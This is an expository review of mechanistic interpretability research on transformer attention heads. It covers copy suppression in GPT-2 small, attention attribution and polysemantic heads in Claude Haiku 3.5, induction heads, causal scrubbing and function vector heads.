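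In the published version of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) report a much worse match for head 10.7 when the query is a token that is present instead of a prediction. The median rank of the diagonal entry in its row is 1 for predictions and between 64 and 79 for tokens that are present, depending on the exact vectors used. Duplicate token head 3.0 shows the reverse, with a median rank of 2 for tokens that are present and over 1,900 for predictions. Head 10.7 therefore responds to what the model predicts, not just to repetition.

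Both tables assume that each position carries information about a single token. In a real run, the residual stream at "and" also contains other information that earlier layers have written there, such as grammar and topic.

### Keeping only the claimed mechanism

An ordinary ablation removes a whole head and measures the damage. McDougall and colleagues removed everything that the head does except copy suppression. If the description is right, this should do little damage. Their ablation restricts the head in two ways:

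- On the output side, they took what the head writes on account of each earlier token and kept only the part that lowers that same token's logit.
- On the attention side, they kept what the head writes on account of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at the current position. They replaced the rest with averages.

In the "All's fair" example, this leaves the head's attention to "love" and its push against "love", and nothing else. They applied the test only to the head's direct effect on the logits, which is most of what it does. Removing the direct effect raises the model's average loss by 0.0102, while removing its effects through later components raises it by 0.0016. (Loss is the training penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability.)

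The score compares the model's predictions before and after an ablation. If π(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to token t, and π′(t) is the probability after the ablation, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

D(π ‖ π′) = Σ_t π(t) log [π(t) / π′(t)]

This is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. McDougall and colleagues averaged it over many positions in OpenWebText and defined

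effect explained = 1 − (average D with only copy suppression kept) / (average D with the head's direct effect mean-ablated)

Suppose removing the head shifts the predictions by 0.10 on average, and keeping only its copy suppression shifts them by 0.02. Copy suppression then explains 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80%, of the head's effect. A perfect description would score 100%, and one that preserved nothing useful would score 0% or less.

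The table includes the main result, which is 76.9%, along with variants that change the measure or the restriction.

| What the test restricts | Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Output side only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Attention side only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both sides | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both sides | Net change in loss | 82% |
| Both sides | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
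| Attention, recomputed from the predicted token alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| Attention, recomputed with related tokens and fitted corrections | KL divergence | 61% |

### What 76.9% does and does not establish

The first three rows show that most of the shortfall is on the output side. One likely reason is that the head also lowers close relatives of the word it attends to. In 42% of cases of strong attention, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head lowered most, but not the first. In nine out of ten of those cases, the token it lowered most was a variant of the same word, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The output restriction discards much of this effect because it keeps only the lowering of the exact token attended to. McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" would be a better name for what the head does.

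The 76.9% score is a ratio of averages, so it mostly reflects the positions where removing the head changes the predictions most. The description does best at those positions, explaining 88.1% of the effect in the 1% of cases where the head matters most. The score is therefore not the share of occasions on which the head performs copy suppression.

The score also depends on the measure. It fell to 45% when McDougall and colleagues counted every change in loss, up or down. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens the model assigns very low probability, so if the actual next token is one of these, the head can change the loss a lot while barely changing the divergence.

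The score for 10.7 should be compared with the scores of other heads rather than with 0%. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to the other heads in layers 9 to 11, 10.7 scored highest, but many of the others also kept more than half of their effect. A score of 50% would therefore be weak evidence that a head performs copy suppression, and the case for 10.7 depends on the weights and the ablation together.

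The last two rows of the table show the largest gap. The attention restriction that scores 95.2% uses the model's predictions only to choose which earlier tokens to keep. For those tokens, it keeps the head's actual attention, whatever produced it. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention to each earlier token using only the part of the residual stream that predicts that token. The score dropped to 25%. It rose to 61% when they included predictions of related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary.

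A strong prediction indicates fairly well which words the head may suppress, but not how much it will attend to them. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain when the head acts or how strongly. Part of its query comes from something in the residual stream other than the predicted token. They do not know what this is, but they doubt it means the head has a second, unrelated function. In 39 of the 57 worst failures among 6,000 cases in the 61% test, the head attended most to a capitalised word, which suggests that the test was missing some suppression of names.

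If head 10.7 has one main job, it may be unusual. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic, meaning that they perform several unrelated functions. They used a second network to break down each attention layer's output into many simpler signals, then inspected the ten signals most associated with each head.

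### Back to the indirect-object task

Ablating the name movers makes head 10.7 lower "Mary" less, which copy suppression explains because the head then has a weaker prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name movers' input to the negative heads with values from sentences containing three different names. Both negative heads then attended about equally to the two names.

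They also measured how much of the self-repair this explains. After ablating the name movers, they added up the changes in each later component's contribution to the logit difference. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total. The backup heads work in the opposite way, because the name movers' output normally makes them attend less to the name, so they attend to it more after ablation. The explanation is incomplete even for the negative heads. The name movers direct 10.7's attention to "Mary" partly by predicting that name, but the rest of their output has a slightly larger effect.

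The two negative heads also interact. When 10.7 lowers a word's logit, 11.10 has a weaker prediction to respond to, so ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. Ahmad and colleagues found the same dependence in 2026 when they gradually reduced the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Of the ten later heads they could test, 10.7 opposed that signal most strongly, before any ablation, though its response was noticeably curved. The contribution of 11.10 first fell and then rose. When they controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10's response became nearly linear and almost four times as steep. Ablating 10.7 alone would therefore lead a researcher to underestimate how much suppression it normally supplies. These results come from one task in one small model.

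### Why a model would learn to suppress its own predictions

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations and call them all speculative. The first is close to the original guess about hedging: extra confidence reduces the loss only a little when the model is right but increases it a lot when the model is wrong. As support, removing 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident overall. But the head's effect on confidence could be a by-product of suppression that arose for another reason.

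The second explanation is that early heads learn to copy words indiscriminately, because most words become more likely once they have appeared, and later heads correct the excess copying. The third is that using one matrix to both read and predict tokens makes the model prone to repeating the current token. This cannot be the whole explanation, since weaker suppression heads also occur in models with separate matrices.

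Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, report results that fit the second explanation. They used the same kind of weight test to find suppression heads in six Pythia models trained on the same data. On IOI prompts, the preference for the right name peaks in the middle layers and then falls in the four smaller models, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. Suppression also shrinks, from about 25% of the final logit difference in the 410-million-parameter model to about 5% in the 12-billion-parameter model.

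Gupta and colleagues propose that suppression develops to correct the overshoot. Suppression and overshoot broadly rise and fall together during training in the four models they followed, but they did not intervene on either, so this remains a hypothesis. They counted only two suppression heads in each model. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, as McDougall and colleagues suspect based on weak suppression heads in two Llama 2 models, some of the apparent decline would come from heads that Gupta and colleagues did not count.

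## Attention heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that do more than their first description says

GPT-2 small has few enough heads for researchers to compare them all. In larger models, many researchers trace a behaviour through features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that is active on relatively few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "this is the name of an aunt or uncle". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show a model's computation on one prompt as a graph of features. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a second network that computes roughly the same outputs from features, then calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the logits. Researchers at Anthropic used these graphs to study Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model the company released in 2024.

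The contributions add up only if every step between two features is linear, and attention is not, because the attention weights depend on the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues therefore recorded the attention weights on the prompt and treated them as constants. The resulting graph shows what the heads carried from one position to another, but not why they attended to those positions.

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" token but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it came after an earlier "Aunt". Researchers could fill this gap from what they already knew about induction heads. A similar gap was harder to fill for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that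 is active on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model singles out 1945 as correct.

Ameisen and colleagues say they chose case studies in which attention was not central, and that in many other cases leaving attention unexplained made their graphs "essentially useless". The published graphs are therefore a poor guide to how often the method works.

### Why a head attends to one token and not another

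Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position i to position j is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active features. Write x_i as Σ_m a_m u_m and x_j as Σ_n b_n v_n, where u_m and v_n are the features' directions and a_m and b_n are their strengths. Then

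score = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (u_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_n)

Each term pairs one feature at the query position with one feature at the key position. The sum equals the attention score exactly when it includes extra terms for constants and for what the features don't capture. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend. Kamath and colleagues call this query-key attribution.

They also calculated which heads matter for a given connection in the graph. If feature s at position j influences feature t at position i, each head's share of that influence is

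a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) A_ij

where A_ij is the attention weight, and the a's and v's are the two features' strengths and directions.

An attention score can have several independent causes. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Haiku answers "Sue". One large term in the head's score pairs a "Mary" feature with a "token after Mary" feature, as the usual induction account predicts. Another pairs an aunt-or-uncle feature at one position with the same kind of feature at the other. The cross terms are small, so the head combines two separate matches, and a description of only the first would be incomplete.

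Kamath and colleagues checked the aunt-or-uncle match by intervening on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. They removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the "Sally" token only as an input to the keys of a chosen set of heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts. The intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads attend to "Sally" when the first ones stop, a form of self-repair that McGrath and colleagues had named the hydra effect.

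On the World War II question, the important heads attend to whichever option has a "correct answer" feature, and attend more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The method did not show how the model computes that feature, because the relevant inputs came from parts of the activations that the autoencoders did not capture.

When Claude Haiku 3.5 is asked whether a banana is a certain colour, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another group does so if they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to retrieve the colour of bananas first and then compare, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads also distinguish correct from incorrect sums in prompts such as "18+5=23?", so their role extends beyond colours.

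The method explains a single attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A head may attend to a token mainly because the other tokens scored lower, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) attributes scores differently, by splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few components with interpretable meanings, such as a word's semantic category.

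### From one prompt to ordinary text

Kamath and colleagues named each head after its role on the prompt they were studying, but wrote that they did not expect it to play only that role on broader text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined several of Haiku's heads on broader text. HeadVis is a tool that displays a head's attention across many passages and can compute query-key attributions for any pair of tokens in them.

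The simplest case is an induction head that matches sounds. In a passage of verse, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so the head can't be matching a repeated token. The attribution pairs a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in ordinary induction, the head copies the token it attends to, which here is a line break. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". The usual induction score counts only exact repeats of a token, so it is too low for all of these heads. The evidence for the rhyming head is a worked example, not a count over many passages.

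### A line-width head with two other jobs

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to estimate the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and judge whether the next word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found heads that count the characters since the last line break. A partly different set of heads counts the characters between consecutive line breaks, which gives the line width.

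When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these line-width heads on ordinary text, they found three behaviours:

- It attends from a line break to an earlier line break, as the first study described.
- It attends between the two halves of a year. Haiku's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- It attends between the pieces of a long word, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

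The head might process tokens similarly even when they look different to a reader, in which case the three behaviours would be one. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it writes most, and plotted them along the directions in which they vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because a direction with high variation may have no effect on attention. But few of the passages they read fell outside the three groups, and they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

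The experiments on line breaking were unlikely to reveal the counting heads' two other jobs. Gurnee and colleagues plotted what these heads write along the directions that encode character counts, and a signal about years or split words would not appear in such a plot. They also found that removing those directions from the residual stream harms line-break predictions much more than other predictions. But a head that writes to those directions can also write to others, so this result doesn't rule out other jobs. Reading a sample of ordinary passages was enough to find both.

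The attributions did not reveal the limits of each job. In prompts containing years, they paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the particular three-digit ending, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues then varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They give no reason for the cutoff, and it might lie elsewhere in another prompt. An attribution breaks down the score on one chosen example, so attributions for years like 1776 don't show that 1987 is different. Testing all thousand years takes little compute and doesn't require interpreting features.

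### An answer-selection head that nobody can describe precisely

Another head named in the multiple-choice experiments is the answer-selection head, which attends to the correct option and copies its label. Luger and colleagues looked at the passages on which this head is most active, and none of the top ones was a multiple-choice question. Such questions make up a tiny part of ordinary text, so a head devoted to them would be a strange use of the model's capacity.

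The plots that had separated the line-width head's functions showed one continuous cloud for this head, but attributions were more informative. Luger and colleagues compared a multiple-choice question, a piece of code that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each, when the model was about to produce some content, the head attended to an earlier position with a matching marker of relevance and copied the information there. But the features differed completely between the cases. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice answers is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head might therefore have one general function or many specific functions that follow the same pattern.

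The weights offer some evidence that the head has a single function. Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps close to it. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other kinds of text. These features are almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the key matrix brings them together. When the researchers did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, all the closest features concerned years.

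Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single function, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and they have no description precise enough to test, since "attends to relevant content" can be made to fit almost any case of copying after the fact. The account of copy suppression in head 10.7 was precise enough to test with an ablation. A similar test of the answer-selection head would require a rule that identifies the relevant content in a passage before anyone looks at the attention. They note that if such a rule were written down, another model could check it against every passage in the dataset.

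The original description was therefore too narrow because it covered only one instance of a broader function, whereas the line-width head's description covered only one of several unrelated functions. Looking at the passages where a head is most active shows that its description is too narrow, but not which of these two mistakes was made.

### A suppression head that passed 98% of a controlled test

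Another head in Haiku's middle layers attends mostly between places, and sometimes between people and teams, but not always between names that belong together. In one passage it attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for his time with the Nets. Luger and colleagues then tested the head on sentences they wrote themselves. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of Modrić, who did. From "Europe" it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

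They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and stated that all were in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Choosing a city at random would pick the foreign one 20% of the time.

Part of the reason is in the weights. Luger and colleagues computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, then subtracted the averages. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. (Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for the same direction.) In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the query and key matrices reverse the relationship. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

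This pattern explains why the head attends little to a country's own cities. It explains much less about why the head attends to foreign ones, since a similarity near zero adds almost nothing to the score. Suppressing four cities in a list of five may be enough to give the fifth the highest attention weight, but it may not be enough in ordinary text, where the softmax includes hundreds of other tokens.

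The match with ordinary text is indeed poor. Some of the head's most active passages don't mention places, and in others it attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. One puzzling passage described a trip to Zambia. From "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head attended with a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Luger and colleagues traced the cause in three steps:

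1. The largest term in the attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a".
2. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes Zambian features at "a".
3. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Replacing it with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, gave 0.10. With each of the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27.

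The swaps fit same-set suppression, because the head avoids "a" when both ends of the connection concern Zambia, but they leave much unexplained. If being a different country were all that mattered, the other countries should have come close to 0.87, but their median was less than a third of that. In addition, the country attended to the item that did not fit in the test sentences, whereas in this passage the attention came from the item that did not fit. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated one part of what the head does with places.

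The 98% result was accurate for sentences of one form, but only tests on ordinary passages showed how little that form covers. For the line-width head, ordinary passages revealed a list of functions and a controlled sweep corrected the description of one of them, so neither kind of check can replace the other. The Zambia passage also shows why reading attention patterns can fail even on ordinary text. The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, and its position held the relevant information only because an earlier head had written it there.

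### How common are heads with several functions?

Researchers had documented such heads before HeadVis. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues described heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They identified these heads from the weights, by testing each head on a set of numbers, days, months and letters. For "Monday", the head's output has to favour "Tuesday" over every other day. A successor head has to pass this test for more than half the tokens in the set. The set contains no other kinds of token, so a head can pass and still do other things.

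Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages from The Pile, a large collection of training text, and measured where the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B improved the model's predictions. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the improvement. The head also copied earlier words, favoured larger numbers over smaller ones, and completed acronyms, such as the "MR" that follows "Medical Research Council Technology (". Another 28.7% of the improvement came from cases that fitted none of these categories.

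Kissane and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic, based on the following count of all 144 heads.

| Relation between a head's ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| Polysemantic | 118 |

The last row contains 81.9% of the heads. The figure of over 90% counts every head outside the first row, including eight that Kissane and colleagues label plausibly monosemantic with a minor exception. Without those eight, the figure falls to 85%.

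They regard their figure as a lower bound, because a head with ten related features may have other functions further down the list. They also confirmed one case without using features. Head 10.2, one of the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, had features for copying digits and for completing web addresses. Ablating it hurt performance on each task's test set more than ablating any other head in its layer.

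The method can also label a head polysemantic when it arguably has only one function. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of the text. The person who labelled them called the head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but tracking context could equally count as a single function. The answer-selection head would raise the same problem, since it uses different features for quizzes, code and dialogue. The percentage of heads classed as polysemantic therefore depends partly on how broadly a function is defined.

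Newer surveys cover larger models but have not settled the question. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) breaks the weights of every head in Llama 3.2-1B into separate directions and uses a language model to label the most important ones. One head in layer 11 has directions related to Halloween and others that locate positions in the text. A method that gives each head one label would have called it a "Halloween head" and missed the directions that locate positions.

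In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. He set aside the attention that heads give to a few fixed tokens, such as the first, when the heads have nothing to contribute. He divided the rest among twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current one. One head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median head gave only 23% of its attention to its main operation.

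Most of Oskin's operations depend on where a token is, not what it means, so a head with a single purpose can look diffuse if its targets are sometimes near and sometimes far. These numbers therefore do not show that 1,005 heads are polysemantic. When he merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure.

A head's first description may also be more reliable in larger models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined heads that appear to help settle the meaning of ambiguous words, in models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. Changing the words' position or part of speech disrupted the heads in the smaller model much more than those in the larger one. The smaller model's heads may perform a simpler operation that happens to help with ambiguity. The paper compared only two models on one task, and it tested the heads' robustness, not whether they have other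 functions.

### Whether the head is the right unit

Luger and colleagues suspect it is not. For MLPs, researchers can train a network of simpler parts that reproduces much of what the layer does. They have no equally good method for attention, and HeadVis lists several reasons.

A polysemantic neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. An attention head can write in many directions. The line-width head could write about years in one direction and about line width in another, and later layers could distinguish the two without help from any other head. Luger and colleagues propose testing this directly by building three heads that each do one of the line-width head's jobs, then checking whether together they reproduce its output. They have not carried out this test.

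The opposite problem is attention superposition, in which one function is spread over several heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) report evidence of it in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They trained replacement attention layers with thousands of small heads. Each small head can write in only one direction, and few are active at a time. About 25% of the small heads correspond to several of the original heads. Luger and colleagues nevertheless say they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

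The two positions are compatible because Luger and colleagues set a higher standard. They require a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when one looks at several together. In one example from He and colleagues, a small head that predicts "you" by induction is split almost equally between two heads of Pythia-160M, each of which is recognisable as an induction head on its own.

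One drawback of small heads is that they split a broad function into many pieces, because each head writes in a single direction. He and colleagues list, among others, separate small heads for induction on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian. Luger and colleagues think such pieces are sometimes better understood as one behaviour. They suspect that even the right unit for the answer-selection head would be too complex to reduce to a few simple directions, and researchers have little experience describing such objects.

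Checking a head on ordinary text has become much easier. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced that the website Neuronpedia offers HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Anthropic's open-source release of the tool doesn't let users enter their own sentences, so a sweep like the one that found the 1986 limit may still require separate code.

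## Induction heads: testing a well-known explanation by causal scrubbing

Induction heads signal the position of the repeated name in the IOI circuit, and some induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 match sounds or meanings instead of exact tokens. In the simpler original account, which is probably the best-known circuit explanation, an induction head continues text of the form A B ... A with B.

Suppose a passage mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model reads "Dursley" as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley", so A is "urs" and B is "ley". Two heads in different layers then produce the second "ley":

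1. At the first "ley", a previous token head attends one position back and records in the residual stream that "urs" came before.
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position with that record. It finds the first "ley" and attends to it.
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

This takes at least two layers, because a head in the first layer can compare only the tokens themselves, and the token "ley" carries no information about what came before it.

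In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads do much more than repeat names and may account for most in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in the prompt to predict later text, without any change to its weights. The proposal involves two claims that need separate evidence: that models contain heads that copy in the way described, and that these heads account for most in-context learning.

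### From copying to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads by giving models a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token and raised the logit of the token it attended to. They found such heads in every model they studied with more than one layer, including models with up to 13 billion parameters.

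The test shows what a head does but not how. The evidence for the two-head mechanism came from the weights of small models without MLPs. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another mechanism, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the first A and the induction head attends to the position after it.

For the second claim, they measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, and tracked this score as 34 models trained. Early in training, the score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), and induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models showed no such rise and formed no induction heads. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include information about the previous token, one-layer models could form induction heads,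 and their in-context learning improved.

Ablations gave more direct evidence. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning by this measure disappeared. They had no ablations for their large models and only about 15 training snapshots of each, compared with 200 for the small models. They graded their evidence as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
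|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Some examples from large models suggest that induction heads can match by meaning or category, in which case they could contribute to many tasks without literal repetition. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model met the definition on random tokens and also attended to the matching word when a text repeated a sentence in another language. Another attended to earlier lines with the same pattern, so at "January bird" it attended to "April fish" rather than "grey bird". But a few examples can't show how much of in-context learning works this way. As a rival explanation, Olsson and colleagues suggested that other kinds of heads that depend on earlier heads might form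 at the same time and might matter more in large models.

### How causal scrubbing works

The two-head account looks precise enough to test in full, at least in a small model. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a method for doing so. A hypothesis about a network implies that many of its activations are interchangeable. If the hypothesis is right, swapping them all should not harm performance.

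Consider a network that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and a further part, C, play no role. The test then goes like this:

1. Draw the network's computation as a graph, draw the hypothesis as a smaller graph, and state which nodes correspond.
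2. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and work backwards from the output.
3. For each part that the hypothesis includes, choose a random input that gives the same answer at that part. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, since 8 also exceeds 3. Use this input to compute the part's activation, applying the same procedure to everything that feeds into it.
4. For each part or connection that the hypothesis leaves out, use the activation from any random input. This applies to C, and also to the second and third numbers where they feed into A.
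5. Repeat with many reference inputs, and compare the average loss with that of the intact network.

Resample ablation is the special case of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis is only that some part doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing also tests claims about what a part does, which faithfulness, completeness and minimality do not. If A checked whether the first number was even, replacing 5 with 8 would change its output. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements at once, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs.

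### The simple account recovers 35% of the loss

The companion post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 are the induction heads, and head 0.0 is the previous token head. The test passages come from OpenWebText and end in tokens after which induction tends to be useful.

The model's loss on these passages is 0.160. It rises to 0.213 when the induction heads receive a different, randomly chosen passage while the rest of the model reads the right one. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this difference that it recovers:

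loss recovered = (0.213 − scrubbed loss) / (0.213 − 0.160)

In the simple account, an induction head's query and value depend only on the tokens at their own positions, and its key depends only on what the previous-token head copied from one position back. With all three restrictions, the model recovers 35% of the loss. The researchers then relaxed the hypothesis step by step.

| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
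|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the other first-layer heads, with attention that ignores the passage | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unrestricted for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but three heads act in queries as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
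| 5. As 4, with exceptions for the previous token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The combined score in each row is within two points of the product of the other three scores. Moderate errors in the query, key and value therefore compound, so an explanation can fail badly overall even if each part seems tolerable when tested separately.

The refinements add details that the simple account left out. First-layer heads often attend to the current token and write a transformed version of it, which the induction heads also read. The induction heads respond to more than one matching token. Before the second "ley", both "D" and "urs" match the earlier text, which is better evidence of a repetition than "urs" alone. Three first-layer heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token, so averaging their attention over other passages removes information that they normally supply. The previous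 token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

These results are consistent with the claim that heads 1.5 and 1.6 copy repeated text. Olsson and colleagues had already written that induction heads could match on more than one token, and when the Redwood team asked some of them to guess the simple account's score, they were roughly right. The account is a fair summary of what the heads do, but it omits much of the information that determines where they attend.

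A higher score does not always mean a better explanation. Hypothesis 3 scores highest, but it does not specify how four of the heads work, so it permits fewer replacements. Hypothesis 4 scores five points lower but makes a more specific claim. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote a few months later that he did not know how to interpret such percentages. A score of 35% does not mean that an explanation is 35% correct, and nobody had established what score an explanation needs to be useful. He later said that these results helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability.

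### Wrong hypotheses that pass

A low score shows that a hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, but a hypothesis can score high without being right. The post *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with small artificial networks whose workings are known.

In one example, the inputs are two bits and the correct answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The network outputs the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. A researcher proposes that it outputs the second bit. Causal scrubbing then holds the second bit fixed and replaces the first at random. Some wrong answers become right and an equal number of right answers become wrong. The average error stays at 0.5, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

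The same thing can happen in a network that does better than chance. Suppose a network adds up a list of numbers, but its total is always 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, and the hypothesis says that the network ignores it. Replacing that number at random leaves the error at 2 in half of the cases, reduces it to 0 in a quarter and raises it to 4 in a quarter, so the average error is still 2. Such cancellation is more likely when the network performs poorly, and checking the loss on individual examples reveals it.

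A hypothesis can also pass because it is too unspecific. On positive numbers, a network that tests whether 1/x is less than 1/y gives the same answers as one that tests whether x is greater than y. Causal scrubbing can tell the two apart only if the hypothesis specifies the intermediate steps instead of treating the whole comparison as one step.

Redwood Research listed further problems:

- If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't tell which of them a component detects.
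- As with faithfulness scores, leaving out components that lower the right answer, such as the negative name movers, can hide the absence of helpful ones.
- Replacements require inputs that match exactly on the relevant feature. In ordinary text there may be only one passage with a particular name at three particular positions.

One proposed remedy for omissions is to let an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever doing so changes the result most. If the hypothesis leaves out an important mechanism, the adversary can then expose it.

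### Function vector heads

Causal scrubbing tested how two induction heads in a tiny model work, not whether such heads drive in-context learning in larger models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with another candidate, function vector (FV) heads. Researchers extract a function vector, a compact representation of a task, by averaging the outputs of certain heads over many prompts with examples of that task. Adding the vector for "give the antonym" to the residual stream can make a model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them.

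Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on both functions. The induction score is the attention a head pays to the right token in repeated random text. For the FV score, they took prompts with ten examples of a task and shuffled the answers, which makes the examples useless. They then replaced the head's output with its average on unshuffled prompts:

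FV score = P(right answer with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer on the shuffled prompt)

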